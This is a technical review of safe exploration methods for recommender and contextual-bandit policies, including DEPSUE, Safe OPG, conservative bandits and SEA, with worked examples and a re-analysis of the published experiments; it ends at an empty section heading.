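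Dwork and colleagues offer methods that allow many checks on the same held-out data by limiting what each check reveals. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares an average on the training data with the same average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives an answer with added noise. SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions and works well when most answers are as expected. Safe OPG would have to change to use either algorithm, because λ currently depends on the exact bound.

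The betting bound remains valid if an analyst checks one fixed policy repeatedly as new records arrive, but that doesn't by itself make the bound valid for a policy that changes in response to the results.

Collecting new data for each check keeps the test data independent of the policy, but errors still accumulate across checks. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) alternate between training a policy and testing it on new samples until a lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated value. They use new samples to avoid the multiple-comparisons problem. But if each of ten tests has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, and the service deploys the first policy to pass, the overall chance of deploying an unsafe one can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Running each test at δ/10, or 0.5%, would keep that chance below 5%.

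### What the convergence theorem assumes

Kiyohara and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training has a suitable end point. This is a local saddle point, a combination of π and λ that is stable under small changes, where the policy meets the constraint on the second fold. Two of the assumptions are mild: the estimated value must be finite, and at least one available policy must have a lower bound above C.

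The remaining assumption is that a policy is safe if it imitates the logging policy closely enough. Formally, there must be a level C′ such that any policy with R(π) > C′ on the first fold has V̂₋(π) > C on the second. This assumes much of what the theorem is meant to show, and it can fail when the logging policy performs poorly and concentrates its probability on a few actions.

In the ten-action example, the poor, peaked logging policy has a threshold of 0.1045. The policy that maximises the imitation term still picks the worst action 83% of the time, because that action supplied most of the logged rewards. Its lower bound from half the log is about 0.101, so even the closest imitation fails the check. A policy that chooses evenly among the seven better actions has a bound of about 0.132, so a safe policy exists. If Safe OPG relied on raising λ to find it, the bound might never reach C,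 and the algorithm would return a failed policy after the last pass.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the updates reach the saddle point. In the proof, the multiplier enforces R(π) > C′, but the algorithm adjusts λ according to V̂₋(π) − C. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) warn that methods of this type are not guaranteed to work for non-convex models such as neural networks. They instead use a random mixture of models, and prove that two are enough for a single constraint, whereas Safe OPG returns only its latest policy.

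### When there are many actions

A valid bound is of little use if training cannot find a good policy. Aouali and Sakhi argue that with very large catalogues, how easy an objective is to optimise matters more than how accurately it estimates policy value.

The update formulas in the ten-action example suggest why. The predicted reward changes an action's score in proportion to the action's current probability. If a million songs start out equally likely, even an excellent song's score barely changes. Aouali and Sakhi prove that objectives of this kind, including those based on importance weights, can stall training for a number of steps that grows with the number of actions. The number of poor local maxima can grow exponentially.

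The gradient of reward-weighted imitation on a rewarded action does not vanish when the policy gives that action a small probability. Aouali and Sakhi prove that, for policies whose scores are linear in their parameters, the only local maximum of the reward-weighted imitation objective is the global one. This guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network trained end to end, although the gradients still tend to be well behaved.

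Experiments compared importance-weighted objectives with imitation objectives on film, live-streaming and book data with 60,000, 200,000 and 1 million actions respectively. Small changes in batch size or learning rate could ruin training with importance weights, while the imitation objectives stayed stable and produced better policies on all three datasets. However, the imitation objectives were extremely inaccurate as estimates of policy value. In smaller versions of the film data, with 100 to 5,000 actions, an imitation objective still produced the better policy by the end of training, although importance weighting improved faster at first when there were few actions.

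Aouali and Sakhi tried four pessimistic objectives, which penalise uncertainty or distance from the logging policy, including one based on logarithmic smoothing. None beat imitation at any penalty strength. A penalty strong enough to make training easy also kept the policy too close to the logging policy. Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, draws the same conclusion, but it is part of the same line of work.

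These experiments measured average reward, not how often a policy fell below a threshold, so they don't show that a safety test is unnecessary. They suggest that the bound is more useful as a final test than as a penalty during training. They also give a reason to keep an imitation term in Safe OPG beyond making the policy more cautious, since the term makes the policy easier to train.

The best-performing imitation objective in these comparisons corrects for how often the logging policy chose each action. It replaces each reward rᵢ in the imitation term with rᵢ/max{π0(aᵢ|xᵢ), c}, where the constant c limits the weight of very rare actions. In the poor, peaked example, with c no higher than 0.0125, the resulting policy picks the worst action 6% of the time, compared with 83% for the original imitation policy. Its value is 0.2125, and its lower bound from half the log is about 0.126, above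 the threshold. It would therefore allow an exploration share of about 17%, whereas the original imitation policy could not be approved using the same log.

Even with corrected weights, the trained policy doesn't explore, because it gives every unseen action a probability of zero. Aouali and Sakhi got better results by restricting policies to actions that the logging policy could choose. A service that trains this way has to add unseen actions afterwards. It could test the logged-only policy once on untouched records and use the resulting bound to set the exploration share, but it would still need another way to decide which unseen actions to try.

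## Deploying in rounds and spending the safety margin

With a single log, the lower bound has to exceed the threshold without counting any reward from unseen actions. A service that deploys a policy and then trains again can measure how far that policy exceeded the threshold, and its new log holds rewards for the previously unseen actions the policy tried. DEPSUE, the second method proposed by Kiyohara and colleagues, uses both kinds of information in the next round.

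### How DEPSUE works

The operator first chooses the number of deployments, K, according to how much each one costs. Kiyohara and colleagues consider two to five enough to be useful. Round k then has four steps:

1. Split the log from the previous round into two folds. Round one uses the log from π0.
2. Train a policy πₖ with Safe OPG, using any objective that encourages exploration, such as predicted value plus entropy.
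3. During training, use the second fold to check that V̂₋(πₖ) + V̄₁ + … + V̄ₖ₋₁ > kC.
4. Deploy πₖ, record its average reward V̄ₖ, and keep the new records as the log for round k + 1.

The earlier values V̄₁ to V̄ₖ₋₁ are plain averages of observed rewards. They need no importance weights, because each policy collected its own data. If we move them to the other side, the check becomes

V̂₋(πₖ) > C − M, where M = (V̄₁ − C) + … + (V̄ₖ₋₁ − C).

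The safety margin M is zero in round one, so the ordinary Safe OPG check applies to the first policy. In later rounds, a positive margin lowers the threshold for passing that check, so the multiplier λ stops rising sooner and the policy has to imitate the logged data less.

The margin can also be negative. If a policy passes the check by luck and then performs badly, the next round's policy has to make up the measured shortfall. This corrects some errors automatically, but if the shortfall is large enough, no policy can pass. DEPSUE has no rule for that case, though a service could add one by returning to the logging policy until the margin recovers.

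### A two-round example

In the ten-action example with the spread logging policy, C is 0.19 and the policy that always picks the best logged action has a lower bound L of 0.25. Unseen actions can therefore get up to 24% of traffic in round one. Suppose the service gives 20% of traffic to two new songs and the rest to the best logged song, and nobody plays the new songs. The measured value is about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which leaves a safety margin of 0.05.

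In round two, the lower bound only has to exceed 2 × 0.19 − 0.24 = 0.14. The service drops the two failed songs and tries two newer releases. The first policy collected about 8,000 records of the best logged song instead of 1,250, which raises L from 0.25 to about 0.284. The newer releases can therefore get up to 1 − 0.14/0.284 ≈ 51% of traffic, compared with 44% if L had stayed at 0.25.

If nobody plays the newer releases either, a policy that gives them 44% of traffic is worth 0.56 × 0.3, or about 0.17, which is below C. The average over the two rounds is still about 0.20, so the policy satisfies DEPSUE's requirement.

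### From unseen to rarely seen

Now suppose one of the two songs in round one succeeded, earning 0.4 per offer. It received 10% of traffic, so the new log has about 1,000 records of it, and a policy that always picks it has a lower bound of about 0.336. The service could switch to the song entirely without using the safety margin.

This works because only two songs shared the exploration. If 200 songs had shared the same 20%, each would have about ten records. A policy that always picked the successful song would give that song's records a weight of 1,000, and HCOPE's lower bound would be negative for every clipping threshold. The song would be in the support of the new logging policy, but the service still couldn't prove that it was good. Kiyohara and colleagues' film simulation also divides exploration among many items. With five rounds, it uses 100,000 records per round, so a 10% exploration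 share spread over 200 unseen films gives each film about 50 records.

A round can also lose evidence, because DEPSUE computes the next bound from the latest log alone. The first policy in the example never picks the six middling songs, so in round two they have no more support than a new release, even though the original log has 1,250 records of each. Pooling the logs and weighting records by the average logging policy would keep that evidence.

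The exploration share is harder to interpret after round one because Kiyohara and colleagues define it by the original logging policy, π0. A song that π0 never picked still counts as novel in round five, even if the service has thousands of records of it by then. A rising share can mean that the service is taking more risk with unknown songs, or that it has found good songs that π0 never picked and is using them.

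### An average constraint or a limit on every policy

Kiyohara and colleagues describe DEPSUE as meeting a safety requirement at every deployment, but this requirement applies to the average value of all policies deployed so far. It is weaker than the condition Pr(V(π) > C) ≥ 1 − δ that they set for a single policy, and the difference grows with the number of rounds.

Suppose the service keeps earning 0.24 per round and lets the margin accumulate. The table shows what the next policy would need, with L held at 0.25. In an experiment on labelling Wikipedia articles, Kiyohara and colleagues calculated the margin with each earlier value capped at 1.05 times the logging policy's value. That cap would be 0.21 here, and the last two columns apply it.

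| Round | Required bound | Largest share | Required bound with cap | Largest share with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 24% | 0.19 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 44% | 0.17 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 64% | 0.15 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 84% | 0.13 | 48% |
| 5 | −0.01 | 100% | 0.11 | 56% |

Without the cap, the requirement is negative by round five, so a policy that picks only unseen actions would meet it. The cap slows this decline but still allows a policy whose guaranteed value is little more than half the logging policy's.

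That is acceptable when good results in one period can make up for bad results in another. *Conservative Bandits* imagines a company called Zonlex that wants to test new website content but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue, because it needs the cash to operate. An average constraint makes sense for Zonlex because money earned in March can pay for an experiment in April. A streaming service that reports its results each quarter may be in the same position.

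In a hospital, each policy needs its own safety limit, because a patient who receives a poor treatment in round two gains nothing from the good outcomes of round one's patients. The same is true of a service that loses customers after one bad month, since the people who left don't benefit from a good average. Thomas and colleagues apply such a limit in Daedalus, their algorithm for repeated deployment. Every new policy must pass a test against a performance level that the user sets, however well earlier policies performed.

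Some work on conservative bandits sets a stricter limit that applies to each decision. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every chosen action to be at least a fixed fraction of what the baseline action would have earned. If the service must assume an unseen action could earn nothing, this rule forbids trying it even once. The paper's algorithm can still explore because rewards are assumed to be a linear function of known features, so results for one action give information about others.

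A service can also combine an average constraint with a floor for each round. In the example, a floor of 0.15 would limit the share to 40% in both round two, where it would otherwise be 44%, and round five. This would be a sensible default for most recommender systems because it lets the service use its surplus but limits how bad any one month can be.

### Measured values are not exact

DEPSUE allows for sampling error in the new policy's value but not in the values of earlier policies. When the true value is 0.24, an average of 10,000 yes-or-no rewards has a standard error of about 0.004, and the average is too high about half the time. The errors can also reinforce each other, because DEPSUE uses the latest log both to measure the previous policy's value and to compute the lower bound for the next one. A sample of unusually generous listeners therefore raises both.

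The repair is to subtract an allowance from the total of past rewards. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, do this for an online learner. They observe that the differences between observed and expected rewards form a martingale, meaning that each difference is zero on average given everything that happened before. Limits on the sum of such differences hold even though each policy depends on earlier results. For rewards between 0 and 1, one standard limit, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, gives an allowance of

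√(m ln(1/δ)/2)

on the total reward from m decisions. With 10,000 decisions and δ = 0.05, this is about 122 rewards, or 0.012 per decision. The first round then counts as 0.228, and the second needs a bound above 0.152, which reduces the largest share from 44% to 39%.

A single allowance for the whole history is better than a separate one for each round. After four rounds of 10,000 decisions, four separate allowances would reduce the safety margin by about 0.049, while a single one would reduce it by about 0.024.

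DEPSUE's formula also gives every round the same weight, however long it lasts. If round two in the example ran for ten times as many decisions as round one, the average reward per decision could fall to about 0.17 even though the two policy values averaged 0.20. Weighting each value by the number of decisions in its round would raise the required bound for round two from 0.14 to 0.185 and cut the largest share from 44% to 26%. An operator who doesn't know how long a round will last should therefore fix its length before calculating the share.

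### Errors add up over rounds

Each check can fail with probability δ, and more rounds mean more chances to fail. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds of Daedalus was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 25% for five rounds and 100% for twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing.

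The limit of kδ comes from Boole's inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or about 23% for five rounds. Thomas notes that nobody has shown whether this smaller limit applies to Daedalus, whose rounds share training data. The two limits differ little for a handful of rounds.

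A service can keep the total at δ by running each of K checks at δ/K. In the five-round example, each check would use δ = 0.01, which lowers L in round one from 0.25 to 0.239 and the largest share from 24% to 20%. The allowance for past rewards also needs part of the error budget, so with two rounds, the two lower bounds and the allowance each get δ/3. If the service applies both repairs and uses the new log, the largest share in round two is 45%, compared with 51% without the repairs. The repairs therefore lower the largest share only a little when each round has thousands of decisions.

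Neither repair removes the need for untouched test records, because DEPSUE trains each policy with Safe OPG.

### Short rounds weaken the bounds

Dividing a fixed amount of data among more rounds leaves less for each bound. If the log in round one had 2,000 records instead of 10,000, the lower bound for always picking the best song would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17. No mixture of logged songs would have a bound above about 0.186, so the service could not justify any exploration. Kiyohara and colleagues give each round 1/K of the data to compare different numbers of rounds fairly. In their tests, the few DEPSUE policies that fell below the threshold all came from runs with five rounds.

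A real service doesn't have to divide its data this way, because its original log may cover years of decisions and each later round can run until it has enough records for the next bound. The service can also keep old logs. Daedalus2 keeps all its test data, so its tests become more precise over time, whereas Daedalus discards its test data once it accepts a new policy.

Deploying in rounds can also make better use of the data. On the mountain car problem, Thomas and colleagues compared a single policy change based on 200 runs with Daedalus2, which used the same number of runs in batches of 50. With the approximate bounds, the single change reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Daedalus2 collected its later data with better policies, and that data gave tighter bounds for policies that were better still. The same effect raises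 L from 0.25 to 0.284 after one round in the ten-action example.

### When conditions change

The safety margin depends on rewards being comparable across rounds. Suppose round one runs over a holiday when people listen to more music, and the logging policy would have earned 0.25 that month instead of 0.20. The new policy's 0.24 looks like a surplus of 0.05 over the 0.19 threshold. But 95% of what the logging policy would have earned that month is 0.2375, so the real surplus was only 0.0025.

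The service could detect this with a control group, keeping a random 10% of traffic on the logging policy during every round and calculating the margin as V(πₖ) − 0.95 V(π0), with both values from the same period. This would add sampling error. With 1,000 control decisions and 9,000 others, a 95% lower limit on this difference is about 0.02 below the estimate, which would use up almost half of a margin of 0.05. Longer rounds or a larger control group would reduce this gap. The service could also let old margin expire, on the grounds that a surplus from last year is weak evidence of what users will tolerate now.

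Conditions can also change during a round. DEPSUE checks a policy before deployment and then runs it to the end of the round. If the policy picks unseen actions for 44% of decisions and they fail, the losses continue until the next deployment. A simple stopping rule would help, in which the service monitors the total reward and goes back to the logging policy if the margin runs low. Returning to a known policy takes much less engineering work than training a new one.

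### Raising the threshold instead of spending the surplus

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposes a different way to learn over several deployments. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the production policy and uses importance weights to train a new policy on the logged data. After every decision, SEA computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance and an upper bound on the deployed policy's performance. It deploys the new policy only when the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, and then uses that policy to collect data.

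SEA differs most clearly from DEPSUE after a good first round. With a policy worth 0.24 in place, DEPSUE accepts a successor whose lower bound is above 0.14. SEA requires the successor's lower bound to exceed the current policy's upper bound, which is itself above 0.24. Each improvement becomes the minimum for the next policy. This protects users better but leaves no margin for trying unseen actions, and Jagerman and colleagues acknowledge that SEA cannot guarantee exploration of actions beyond those of the initial policy.

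Their theorem states that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or at least 90% when δ = 0.05. The δ is doubled because either of the two bounds can fail. The guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run, so errors can add up here too. SEA also tests each new policy on the records it used for training, which breaks the independence that HCOPE requires. In the experiments, however, SEA never deployed a worse policy.

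The experiments also show that caution can prevent improvement. In a document-ranking task with very noisy clicks, SEA never replaced the production policy on two of the datasets, even though online learners improved on it. On a third dataset this caution was correct, because the online learner fell below the production policy. A version of SEA that compares plain estimates and ignores the bounds did not fall below the baseline in any of the tested settings, and it often learned faster. On the text dataset RCV1, it earned about 322,000 more rewards than the baseline over a million decisions, compared with 282,000 for SEA. But in these text-classification tests, the baseline sometimes chose at random, so every label had some probability. The tests therefore provide little evidence about dropping the bounds when some actions have no records at all.

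### Conservative bandits

The safety margin is closely related to the budget in *Conservative Bandits*. After t decisions, the budget is the total expected reward so far minus (1 − α) times what the default action would have earned. With α = 0.05, this is the same calculation as DEPSUE's margin, except that it counts each decision instead of each policy.

The 5% rule also follows from the budget. In the ten-action example, each decision by the logging policy earns 0.20 and adds 0.01 to the budget. An unseen action that earns nothing takes away 0.19. The service therefore needs 19 ordinary decisions to offset one such trial, which makes the trial one decision in 20, or 5%.

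*Conservative Bandits* compares two ways to use the budget. BudgetFirst plays the default action until it has saved enough to cover the worst losses that later learning could cause, then learns without restriction. Conservative UCB spends the budget as it builds up, using a lower bound to check that the budget covers each trial. Staying safe adds much less regret under Conservative UCB, where regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always playing the best action. In the worst case, Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to the regret, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies it.

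Garcelon and colleagues found that even Conservative UCB was too cautious in practice. When they gave it perfect knowledge of its budget, its regret was almost the same as an unconstrained learner's, so most of the extra regret came from uncertainty about the budget, not from the constraint itself. Their algorithm counts the rewards it has actually received, minus a small allowance. It also considers every action the budget can cover and picks the most promising one in cases where Conservative UCB would go straight back to the default.

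They also relax the constraint so that it applies only at fixed checkpoints, since a manager may review performance every few days rather than after every click. The learner can then explore early in a period and recover before the next review. DEPSUE's rounds resemble these checkpoints, but unlike an online learner, DEPSUE cannot change its policy between reviews.

These methods must predict rewards for actions they have rarely tried. Earlier ones either treat each action separately or assume that rewards are linear in known features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Its algorithms predict the loss from each action and choose at random, giving lower probabilities to actions with higher predicted losses. They then add up the predicted loss from past exploration, the known loss from past baseline decisions, the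 predicted loss from the new action, and an allowance for prediction error. If the total is within the limit, they take the new action, and otherwise they use the baseline. In tests on classification datasets, the algorithms kept to the constraint and had lower regret than a conservative linear method.

After 10,000 exploratory decisions with δ = 0.05, the allowance in their theorem is at least 3,700 units of cost, where each decision costs at most one unit. The Azuma–Hoeffding allowance for observed rewards is 122. Deb and colleagues mention that the constraint would be easy to enforce with observed costs, but they need predicted costs to limit how often the algorithm falls back on the baseline. DEPSUE does not need such a limit, so observed rewards suit it better.

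An online learner can also rely on its model more safely than DEPSUE can. If the model overrates a new song, the learner sees the result after one play and can adjust. A policy deployed for a month may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, which is why DEPSUE needs a bound that doesn't rely on the model's predictions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses online trials specifically for actions that the log doesn't cover well. This reduces the number of trials, but the method sets no minimum on performance during them.

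### Learning with few deployments

The idea of limiting the number of deployments comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy makes sequences of decisions. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced deployment efficiency, which counts how many different policies a learner uses to collect data, rather than how much data it collects. A standard algorithm called SAC needs relatively little data, but it updates its policy after every step, so it makes between 100,000 and a million deployments on common test problems.

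Matsushima and colleagues' algorithm, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated walking and running robots in five to ten deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. Between deployments, it trains on imagined experience from several learned models of the robot's movement and keeps each new policy close to the one that collected the latest data. Existing offline methods often made little progress when the researchers reran them after each deployment. BREMEN starts from a random policy and has no performance threshold. Matsushima and colleagues argue that fewer deployments reduce risk because engineers have to validate each policy before using it. DEPSUE adds a formal check to that validation.

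Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few deployments are enough when the amount of data per deployment is fixed in advance and not unrealistically large. For a class of problems with H decisions in sequence and d features, they prove that the number of deployments must grow roughly in proportion to H, even if the policies can randomise. The learner cannot plan how to explore late stages until it knows how to reach them. If each deployed policy must be deterministic, the number must grow in proportion to d × H.

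In a contextual bandit H is 1, so this result does not require more than one deployment for a learner with random policies. A single round that tried every song often enough could collect the information the service needs. DEPSUE spreads exploration over several rounds because a single round like that could violate the safety threshold.

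## What the experiments found across logging policies

Kiyohara and colleagues tested their methods in two experiments, one on recommending films and one on labelling Wikipedia articles. In both, they varied the logging policy and ran each method 30 times per policy. One-round DEPSUE, which is the same as Safe OPG, never fell below the safety threshold. Five-round DEPSUE usually explored more, but it fell below the threshold in a few runs.

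### The film simulation

The film experiment uses GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), which contains a million ratings of 4,000 films by 6,000 users. Kiyohara and colleagues counted a top rating of 5 as a success and anything lower as a failure. They trained a neural network to predict success from features such as the user's age and occupation and the film's year and genre, then treated its predictions as the true probabilities of success. When a policy offers a film in the simulation, the reward is 1 with the predicted probability and 0 otherwise.

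In the experiments, the logging policies chose from 800 randomly selected films, and another 200 were the unseen films. The seven logging policies ranged from one that favoured the worst films to one that nearly always chose among the best. Each log had 500,000 records from 80% of the users, and the other 20% were used for testing. The safety threshold was 95% of the average logged reward.

For comparison, the experiments included two kinds of policy trained without a safety check. The plain learner maximised the predictions of an ordinary reward model, and the CQL-style learner used the conservative reward model. All the methods included the same entropy term.

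The best possible policy earns about 0.31 per decision, and the logging policies earned between 0.200 and 0.289. The columns below show each logging policy's value as a share of the best possible value. The logging policy at 82% chose evenly among the 800 logged films.

| Violations in 30 runs | 65% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 30 | 30 |
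| CQL-style learner | 1 | 17 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DEPSUE, one round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DEPSUE, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DEPSUE, five rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The plain learner is unsafe when the logging policy is good, while the CQL-style learner is unsafe mostly when the logging policy is poor. An operator who doesn't know how good the logging policy is therefore has no way to tell which learner to trust.

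The paper's main text describes DEPSUE as always satisfying the safety constraint in this experiment, but its appendix reports the five violations in the bottom row. These violations were small. The worst policy from five-round DEPSUE had 93.6% of the logging policy's value, compared with 68.4% for the plain learner's worst policy and 81.9% for the CQL-style learner's. The one violation in the 94% column had a relative value that rounds to 0.950, so it barely missed the threshold.

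### How good were the trained policies?

The next table gives the average value of the trained policies, divided by the logging policy's value. We calculated the last row from the reported values of the logging policies.

| Average relative value | 65% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 1.415 | 1.329 | 1.162 | 1.021 | 0.927 | 0.863 | 0.813 |
| CQL-style learner | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 1.009 | 1.043 | 1.016 | 0.999 |
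| DEPSUE, one round | 1.037 | 1.063 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| DEPSUE, two rounds | 1.141 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.011 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| DEPSUE, five rounds | 1.254 | 1.201 | 1.104 | 1.015 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Random choice of logged film | 1.265 | 1.188 | 1.081 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.904 | 0.875 |

The plain learner declined in absolute terms, not just relative to a higher threshold. Multiplying its relative values by those of the logging policies shows that it earned about 0.283 per decision when it learned from the worst logging policy and 0.235 when it learned from the best. After training on half a million records from any of the three best logging policies, it did worse than picking logged films at random, which earns 0.253.

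Kiyohara and colleagues attribute this to the reward model overrating poor films, including unseen ones. But unseen films can't account for all of the failures. With the best logging policy, the plain learner violated the threshold in all 30 runs, yet in 19 of them it gave unseen films less than 10% of traffic. If those films had been as poor as the ones the worst logging policy favoured, a 10% share would have lost only about 3% of the logging policy's value. The rest of the loss in those runs must have come from bad choices among logged films, since a near-optimal policy's log contains little evidence about many of them. The experiment did not include a version without unseen films, a comparison that would have shown how much they contributed.

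The CQL-style learner's value stayed within 6% of the logging policy's on average, whether that policy was good or bad. This fits the learner's tendency to rely too heavily on the log, which helps when the logging policy is good but can easily lead to a violation when it is poor.

DEPSUE's results are safer but modest. With the three poorest logging policies, one-round DEPSUE did worse than random choice, and five-round DEPSUE did about as well. With the three best, every version lost 2% to 3% compared with the logging policy. No version of DEPSUE beat the better of random choice and the logging policy by more than about 2% in any column. An operator wouldn't know in advance which of the two was better, and a log from a very peaked policy may not be enough to prove that random choice is safe. Still, most of DEPSUE's improvement with poor logging policies could have come from choosing more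 randomly, without learning much about which films people like.

The difference in violations could partly reflect Safe OPG's slower training as well as its safety check. The two learners without a safety check had a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times that of Safe OPG, over the same number of steps. Kiyohara and colleagues base this choice on their convergence analysis. A new network usually starts out choosing actions almost at random, and one that takes much smaller steps may stay closer to that starting point.

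### How often they chose unseen films

Kiyohara and colleagues consider a run's exploration adequate if unseen films get at least 10% of traffic. A policy that picked evenly from all 1,000 films would give unseen films 20%.

| Runs in 30 with a share of at least 10% | 65% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 17 | 11 |
| CQL-style learner | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
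| DEPSUE, one round | 0 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DEPSUE, two rounds | 4 | 8 | 21 | 30 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| DEPSUE, five rounds | 15 | 15 | 27 | 29 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

More rounds usually led to more exploration, but with the 76% policy, going from one round to two reduced the number of runs that reached 10%. One-round DEPSUE reached 10% in 28 runs with that policy and in only one run with the slightly better 82% policy. The paper's statement that Safe OPG "hardly chooses novel actions" is therefore too strong for the 76% policy, one of the seven settings.

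The unprotected learners explored erratically. With the random logging policy, the CQL-style learner gave unseen films an average of 16.8% of traffic, but only 5 of its 30 runs reached 10%. To produce that average, those five must have averaged more than half of their traffic on unseen films. A moderate average can therefore come from runs that explored either almost nothing or far too much. DEPSUE was much steadier. With the same logging policy, its two-round version averaged 13.4%, and every run reached 10%.

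With the best logging policy, two-round DEPSUE gave unseen films only 2.1% of traffic and kept 98.2% of the logging policy's value. The simple 5% rule would probably have done better, giving unseen films more than twice as much traffic while keeping about 99.4% of the value. The 99.4% is an estimate, because Kiyohara and colleagues did not run the rule on the film data. It assumes that the unseen films are about as good on average as the logged ones, which they should be because they were chosen at random.

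Unseen films explain little of DEPSUE's loss in this case. If they were of average quality, giving them 2.1% of traffic would cause a loss of about 0.3%, and the other 1.5% would come from changes among logged films. The entropy term is a likely cause of those changes.

### Labelling Wikipedia articles

The second experiment uses Wiki10-31K, a collection of Wikipedia articles and their labels. *The Extreme Classification Repository* (Bhatia, Dahiya and colleagues, 2016) lists 30,938 labels and 20,762 articles, with an average of about 19 labels per article. Kiyohara and colleagues removed labels that applied to more than 1,000 articles and kept 10,000 of the more frequent labels that remained. The logging policy could choose from 8,000 of these, and the other 2,000 were unseen.

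For each article, a policy picks one label. A correct label earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong label earns the same reward with probability 0.2. The logging policy picks either the label that a trained classifier ranks highest for the article or a random one from the 8,000 logged labels. It picks at random 80% of the time in the "poor" setting, 50% in "medium" and 20% in "near-optimal".

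The experiment also includes the 5% rule. The violations column combines the three logging policies, with 30 runs for each.

| Method | Violations in 90 runs | Value: poor | Value: medium | Value: near-optimal | Share: poor | Share: medium | Share: near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 90 | 0.837 | 0.674 | 0.563 | 16.7% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| CQL-style learner | 90 | 0.843 | 0.689 | 0.592 | 28.4% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
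| 5% rule | 0 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one round | 0 | 1.094 | 1.099 | 1.038 | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, two rounds | 0 | 1.057 | 1.087 | 1.030 | 10.0% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five rounds | 2 | 1.032 | 1.010 | 0.968 | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

Five-round DEPSUE violated the constraint twice, both times with the near-optimal logging policy. The paper's text again states that DEPSUE satisfied the constraint "perfectly", although its table shows both violations.

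With that logging policy, the 5% rule beat five-round DEPSUE on every measure. It explored about twice as much, had a higher average value and never violated the threshold. One-round and two-round DEPSUE had higher values than the rule but explored much less. With the medium policy, only the five-round version explored more than the rule, and with the poor policy all three did. DEPSUE is therefore most useful when the current policy could be improved a lot. If the current policy is already good and the main aim is to give new items some exposure, the 5% rule is the better choice on this evidence.

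Extra rounds raised value with the poorest film policies but lowered it in all three Wikipedia settings. This is partly because random choice was better than the poorest film policies, so moving towards it helped, but worse than every Wikipedia logging policy.

### How demanding was the Wikipedia test?

The 5% rule picks unseen labels at random, and its scores imply that such labels average about 0.84, 0.68 and 0.56 times the three logging policies' values. The plain learner did no better than random labelling, scoring 0.837, 0.674 and 0.563, and the CQL-style learner did only slightly better. Both learners show that training on this data can fail badly, but they are weak baselines for judging DEPSUE.

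With at most about 19 correct labels per article, a random label is almost always wrong and earns about 0.2. We can infer from this that the logging policies earned about 0.24, 0.30 and 0.35, and that the classifier's top-ranked label was correct roughly 32% of the time. Kiyohara and colleagues kept only articles with at least one correct label among the 10,000, so a perfect policy would earn 0.8. The policy called near-optimal earned less than half of that, whereas the best film policy earned 94% of the maximum.

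A much simpler policy would have left more room for exploration. Always choosing the classifier's top-ranked label has a value of about 0.39, roughly 65% more than the poor logging policy, whereas one-round DEPSUE gained only 9%. The logging policy chooses that label often, so a log of 500,000 records gives a tight lower bound on the value of always choosing it. At δ = 0.05, our exploration-share formula would allow unseen labels about 41% of traffic with the poor logging policy, 28% with the medium one and 14% with the near-optimal one. These estimated shares are several times DEPSUE's, so its low exploration in this experiment came largely from the policies it trained rather than from the safety requirement.

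### What 30 runs can establish

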